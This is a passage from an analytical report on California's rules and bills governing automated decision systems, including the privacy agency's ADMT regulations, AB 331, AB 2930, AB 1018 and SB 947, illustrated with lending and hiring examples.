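Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone below 60. The ADMT rules would seldom apply to an ordinary personal loan, because the CCPA exempts much of the data in credit reports, as well as data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Laird told the board that the federal act covers almost all the information behind credit cards and bank accounts. But the act protects only people who borrow for personal or household purposes, so the ADMT rules are more likely to apply to a self-employed caterer who wants a business loan, if the lender scores her on her sales and payment records without using a credit report.

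She scores 54, and the software rejects her without anyone looking at the application. The lender has used ADMT to make a significant decision. It should have told her about the model beforehand and, unless it offers an appeal to a human, let her choose another way of being assessed. She can now ask how the model arrived at 54 and what part the score played in the decision. The answer may help her find an error, but the rules do not entitle her to the loan, and an employee who assessed her by hand could also reject her.

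Suppose a loan officer sees the score before the lender decides. The officer understands what the model measures, reads the caterer's accounts and could approve her despite her score of 54. The model is then no longer ADMT under the definition, even if the officer usually agrees with the score. The lender owes the caterer no notice, opt-out or explanation under these rules.

The lender is still using ADMT if the officer has the power to overturn a score but confirms 300 rejections an hour without opening a file, because nobody has analyzed the relevant information. It is also using ADMT if the officer looks only at cases that applicants appeal, because the first decision is still automated. In the second situation, the lender must give the notice and the explanation but can refuse the opt-out.

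The caterer cannot tell these cases apart. A lender that believes its review is genuine will not send her a notice, so she may never learn that a model scored her. She cannot sue under the ADMT rules. The agency would have to examine how the lender's staff actually work, probably after a complaint from someone with little reason to suspect a problem.

### Too weak or too broad?

Consumer and labor groups complained that the board had weakened the rules. The November draft would have covered many tools like the loan officer's, where a score can determine the outcome of most cases in practice even when a conscientious employee makes the final decision.

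Laird replied in April that a narrow definition left room for the Legislature, where pending bills used the broader one. (AB 1018, a bill from that session, would cover similar decisions by statute.) He also reminded the board that it could restore what it had cut. Both points are fair, but neither helps people the rules leave out in the meantime. In July Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, said that California would set the "gold standard" even after the changes. He was comparing California with other states, while the groups were comparing the final rules with the draft. The board had also deliberately moved its definition of ADMT closer to those used in Colorado and Europe.

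At the May meeting Drew Liebert, a member of the agency's board, said that a privacy model in which consumers must protect their own data was "clearly not working". Kemp said that people often lack the time and expertise to use their rights. Neither was speaking about ADMT in particular, but an opt-out has the same weakness because it helps only people who read the notice and act on it.

Business groups argued that the agency had exceeded its authority. Mactaggart supported them in April and listed six likely legal challenges. They included claims that the notices and risk assessments violate the First Amendment by compelling businesses to speak, and that such a brief clause could not support such extensive rules. He accused the agency of regulating AI "through the back door of privacy" and said this would encourage those in Washington who wanted to override state law. He moved to pause the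 work until staff had reported on the legal risks.

Urban replied that the agency's lawyers had considered these risks from the beginning. She added that the CPRA requires rules on ADMT, so dropping them would also create a legal risk. She disagreed that automated decisions fall outside privacy law, saying that using personal information to discriminate against people is a privacy harm.

Urban was right that the board had to write some rule, but that duty did not justify the broad one in the draft. The cuts to the draft resolved much of the objection about authority, since a right to opt out when software alone denies a loan is close to what the clause describes. They did less to resolve the objection about compelled speech, because businesses must still write the notices and assessments.

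Mactaggart objected to the cost of the whole package, citing the agency's own estimates of $3.5 billion in first-year costs and 98,000 lost jobs. Urban answered that most of the cost came from cybersecurity audits, which the CPRA requires every year. The agency's economists put the first-year cost of risk assessments at $207 million. Mactaggart replied that the board could still ask less of small firms, because the CPRA refers to the size and complexity of a business.

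The forecasts were very uncertain. Worthe noted that the estimated effect on the state's economy ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion, and told staff to "just say" so if they did not know. The estimates were also made before the cuts, so they overstate what the final rules will cost businesses.

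## Bills against algorithmic discrimination

The privacy agency's rules leave out tools that only assist a human decision. Legislators had been trying to regulate those tools by statute since 2023. The Lab's involvement in automated decisions started earlier and mostly concerned government and the university rather than private business.

### The Lab and public institutions

CITRIS co-hosted a briefing at the State Capitol, apparently in spring 2019, to support accountability in the government's use of AI. *AI that's fair, reliable, safe*, CITRIS's short notice about the briefing and an accompanying op-ed, says that automated decision systems influence who gets health insurance, parole and job offers. The notice mentions no bill, but it praises the Legislature for "leading the nation" on standards for accountability, privacy and bias. Nonnecke and Cussins Newman viewed the Legislature less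 favorably in their 2019 article.

Nonnecke's most concrete work on the subject was for the University of California. According to CITRIS, she co-chaired a working group on AI that the university convened in December 2020, and the university adopted the group's recommendations in October 2021. The group was asked to recommend standards for the data used in AI tools and to lay the foundation for a permanent council to counter AI's harmful effects, according to the university's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended that the university assess the risks of AI tools when buying them and for as long as it uses them, set up councils on each campus, and create a public database of the tools in use. State bills contain similar ideas, but this isn't evidence that the group influenced them, because impact assessments were already a common proposal.

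The state was slower to examine its own systems. AB 13, a 2021 bill on automated decision systems that state agencies buy, did not become law. AB 302, which became law in 2023, required the Department of Technology to inventory high-risk systems by September 2024. These are systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, jobs, credit or criminal justice. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)*, the law covers the California State University but not the University of California. The University of California therefore has no duty under AB 302 to report its systems, although its own working group had wanted a public list. The inventory also does not require anyone to fix or stop using a biased system.

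There is no known Lab paper, letter or testimony on AB 331 or AB 2930, the two bills that would have gone further.

### AB 331 and AB 2930

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon, wrote both bills. They would have placed duties on developers, who build automated decision systems, and on deployers, who use them on people. Their main provisions were similar except for enforcement.

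| | AB 331 (2023) | AB 2930 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI tools built or adapted to make a consequential decision, or to be a controlling factor in one | Similar at first; later versions covered systems that were a substantial factor |
| Decisions | Jobs, education, housing, health care, credit, criminal justice and other areas | A similar list, cut to employment in August 2024 |
| Discrimination | The tool contributes to unjustified differences in treatment or impact that disfavor a protected group | The same test at introduction |
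| Impact assessments | Every year, sent to the state's Civil Rights Department | Every year, given to the department on request |
| Notice | Before or when the tool is used | Before the decision |
| Alternative process | On request, if the decision rests solely on the tool's output and an alternative is technically feasible | Much the same |
| Enforcement | Public authorities and, from 2026, lawsuits by people harmed | Public authorities only |

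The test for discrimination did not require intent. An employer could fail it by using a tool that ranked older applicants lower, even if nobody knew the tool did so. The word "unjustified" gave the employer a defense. For example, a hospital that hires only licensed nurses will reject some groups more often than others, but it has a good reason to require the license.

It mattered whether a tool had to be a "controlling" factor in a decision or only a "substantial" one, because most employers can truthfully say that a person makes the final choice. The definition in the privacy rules mattered for the same reason. The "substantial" standard covers far more software, including some that does little harm.

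### A résumé-ranking tool

Suppose an employer with 500 staff receives 400 applications for a supervisor's job, half from men and half from women. Software ranks the résumés, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. The software learned from past hires to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. The top 40 are 30 men and 10 women. A woman with a two-year gap ranks 212th and gets a rejection email.

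Under AB 331, the tool would very likely have been a controlling factor for the woman and the other 359 applicants whose résumés nobody read. For the 40 applicants the recruiter considered, the employer could argue that the recruiter was in control. The employer would have had to tell applicants about the tool and might have had to offer another process to anyone who asked. In practice, the woman would have needed to ask for it before she knew her rank.

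The annual impact assessment might have helped her more. It could have shown that the tool put 15% of the men on the shortlist and 5% of the women. The women's rate is a third of the men's, far below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies have used as a rough warning sign. The employer would then have had to consider whether a gap in employment is related to how well someone supervises. If not, the difference is hard to justify. The woman could also have sued the employer under AB 331 from 2026, but she would have had to prove that the tool discriminated and that it harmed her.

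The later versions of AB 2930 would more clearly have covered all 400 applicants, because a ranking that decides whom the recruiter reads about first is probably a substantial factor in her choice. The woman would have received the same kind of notice. She could not have sued under the bill, but she could have complained to the Civil Rights Department, which could have demanded the assessment. The August 2024 version would have changed little for her, since it still covered hiring, but a landlord who used a similar tool to rank tenants would no longer have had any duties under the bill.

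Hiring discrimination was already illegal in California, and applicants can sue over it under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, but evidence is hard to get. A rejected applicant doesn't see how the other applicants fared, so she has little reason to suspect the software. The bills would have helped mainly by requiring someone to look for a pattern of discrimination before she complained.

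Regulators have since closed part of this gap. The state's Civil Rights Council wrote employment rules, in force since October 2025, that require employers to keep records and prohibit them from using automated systems that discriminate. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group, complains that the definition of these systems is so broad that it probably covers any computation used in employment decisions, from résumé screening to performance reviews.

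### How the two bills failed

AB 331 died in May 2023, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file. The bill would have required every covered developer and deployer to send the Civil Rights Department an annual assessment, so the cost of reviewing the assessments is a plausible reason. But the committee's decision also spared the full Assembly a vote on a bill that businesses disliked.

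AB 2930 avoided some of these problems. It did not allow private lawsuits, and the department would have received assessments only when it asked for them. The bill passed the Assembly and reached the Senate floor. In the last weeks of the session, legislators limited it to employment, and on August 31, 2024, it went to the inactive file without a Senate vote. Narrowing it so late suggests its supporters were still looking for votes, though the much narrower bill may also have seemed less worth passing.

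### Cost, scope and the right to sue

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, and the arguments about it are a good guide to the dispute over all three bills. The Orange County Business Council objects in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that the bill would add a new layer of duties to existing privacy, employment and consumer laws. The council argues that uncertainty and the prospect of civil liability would discourage small and midsize companies from adopting useful technology, and that a different set of rules in each state would add to the cost.

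The concern about small firms is reasonable because an assessment costs roughly the same whether a company hires five people a year or five thousand. But many employers buy the same few products, and a developer could test a product once and share most of the results with its customers. The argument about existing laws is weaker because those laws prohibit discrimination, but few require a company to check whether its software discriminates.

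Civil rights and consumer groups wanted companies to have duties that apply before anyone is harmed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)'s *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) supported AB 1018 because the bill would have required companies to test their systems, notify people when using one for an important decision, and explain the result. EPIC joined a coalition of 48 organizations in a letter of support. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity Action as the bill's sponsors.

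The two sides disagreed most sharply about who should enforce the duties. Supporters value a private right of action because public agencies have limited staff and choose their cases, and a company that expects no investigation may treat an assessment as paperwork. For businesses, the worst outcome is a vague standard enforced through private lawsuits, because settling a weak claim can be cheaper than defeating it. Experts for each side would disagree at length about whether a difference in impact is "unjustified."

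Both points have some merit. A compromise law could let people sue for proven discrimination but leave missing or late paperwork to public authorities. AB 331 was fairly close to this, since it required plaintiffs to prove discrimination and actual harm.

Leaving out private lawsuits did not end the opposition, however. AB 2930 left them out and still failed. The last version of AB 1018 relied on the attorney general and other public authorities for enforcement, and OCBC still cited "litigation exposure" as a reason to oppose it. Opponents may dislike private lawsuits more than public ones, but they also object to the duties the bills would impose.

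### What became of AB 1018

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and the bill cleared two Senate committees. In September Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill, so it could return in 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) says the industry's concerns "helped scuttle" the bill that year.

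The bill came back in August 2026 in a much weaker form. According to OCBC, legislators had removed the detailed impact assessments and third-party audits. Developers now mainly had to keep records and give deployers instructions and technical information. Several of the deployers' duties applied only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection or materially worse terms. Deployers also had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.

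The August 28 text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), still covered many kinds of decisions, including those about jobs, housing, health care, insurance and government benefits. It applied to systems that "assist or replace" human judgment by producing a score, classification or recommendation from someone's personal information. It excluded some tools, including spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets, which partly addresses the complaint that such bills cover every computation.

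The employer would have had to notify the woman ranked 212th that it used such a system, though a general statement on its website or an automatic reply to her application would have been enough. After rejecting her, the employer would have had to describe the tool's role in writing. She could then have asked which of her characteristics the tool measured, where the data came from and what most affected the outcome, and she could have appealed. She might well have learned that she didn't get an interview because of the gap in her employment.

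A woman applying for a job would not have learned that the hiring tool shortlisted men at three times the rate of women, and the employer might not have known either. The bill still defined "disparate impact", a difference in a decision's effect on a protected group, but it no longer required the detailed assessments in which companies would have measured it. The bill now dealt mainly with notice and appeal, which help people with errors in their files but do much less to address discrimination.

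The draft also contained faulty cross-references that suggest haste. A clause limiting the legal effect of two definitions cited the wrong subdivision for one of them, and an exemption for financial companies cited a paragraph that did not exist in the stated location. A court could probably have worked out what legislators meant, but the errors were avoidable, and the 2019 article's general argument about careful drafting would apply to them.

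AB 1018 never reached the governor. California requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before a house votes to pass it, so the amendments of August 28 left only the last day of the session for a Senate vote and the Assembly's agreement. The bill was ready for a floor vote on August 30. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), which lists the actions taken on August 31 and September 1, has no entry for it. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, also omits it from the major AI bills passed that year. The bill died when the two-year session ended, so Bauer-Kahan or another legislator would have to introduce a new one.

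### Labor's narrower route

While AB 1018 was stalled, unions pursued bills limited to the workplace. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems, and to notify workers whose discipline or firing was based mainly on such a system. According to HR Dive, McNerney said there were hundreds of "bossware" products and some had caused accidental terminations. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden even businesses that used harmless tools. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records that the veto was sustained in March 2026.

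McNerney's next attempt, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2027. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on a system must have a person corroborate the decision using relevant supporting information. It must also notify the employee when it announces the decision and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used. The law also forbids employers from using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

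The new law avoids Newsom's main objection to SB 7 because it requires employers to give notice only after a decision that relied primarily on the software. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation in addition to other relief. Late amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" in several provisions and deleted references to "deactivation", the term for dropping a driver or courier from an app. Gig workers classed as independent contractors therefore seem to have lost most of the protection. Employees can get only a description of their data, while the earlier version promised a copy of the last 12 months of it.

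The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). So the removal of private lawsuits cannot by itself explain why the bill succeeded where the other bills failed. It was also narrower and had powerful supporters. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labor leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them.

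SB 947 is also a different kind of law from the ones Bauer-Kahan proposed. It requires a person to check individual decisions, and a careful manager may catch a false accusation or a mistaken record. But a manager who reviews one dismissal at a time is unlikely to notice if the software flags older employees twice as often as younger ones.

Its main duties do not cover hiring, so they would not help the woman with the gap in her résumé. She can rely on the Civil Rights Council's rules and the older discrimination law they are based on. From January 2027, if her employer is large enough for the CCPA to apply, the privacy agency's rules should also entitle her to a notice and an explanation, because no human read her application.
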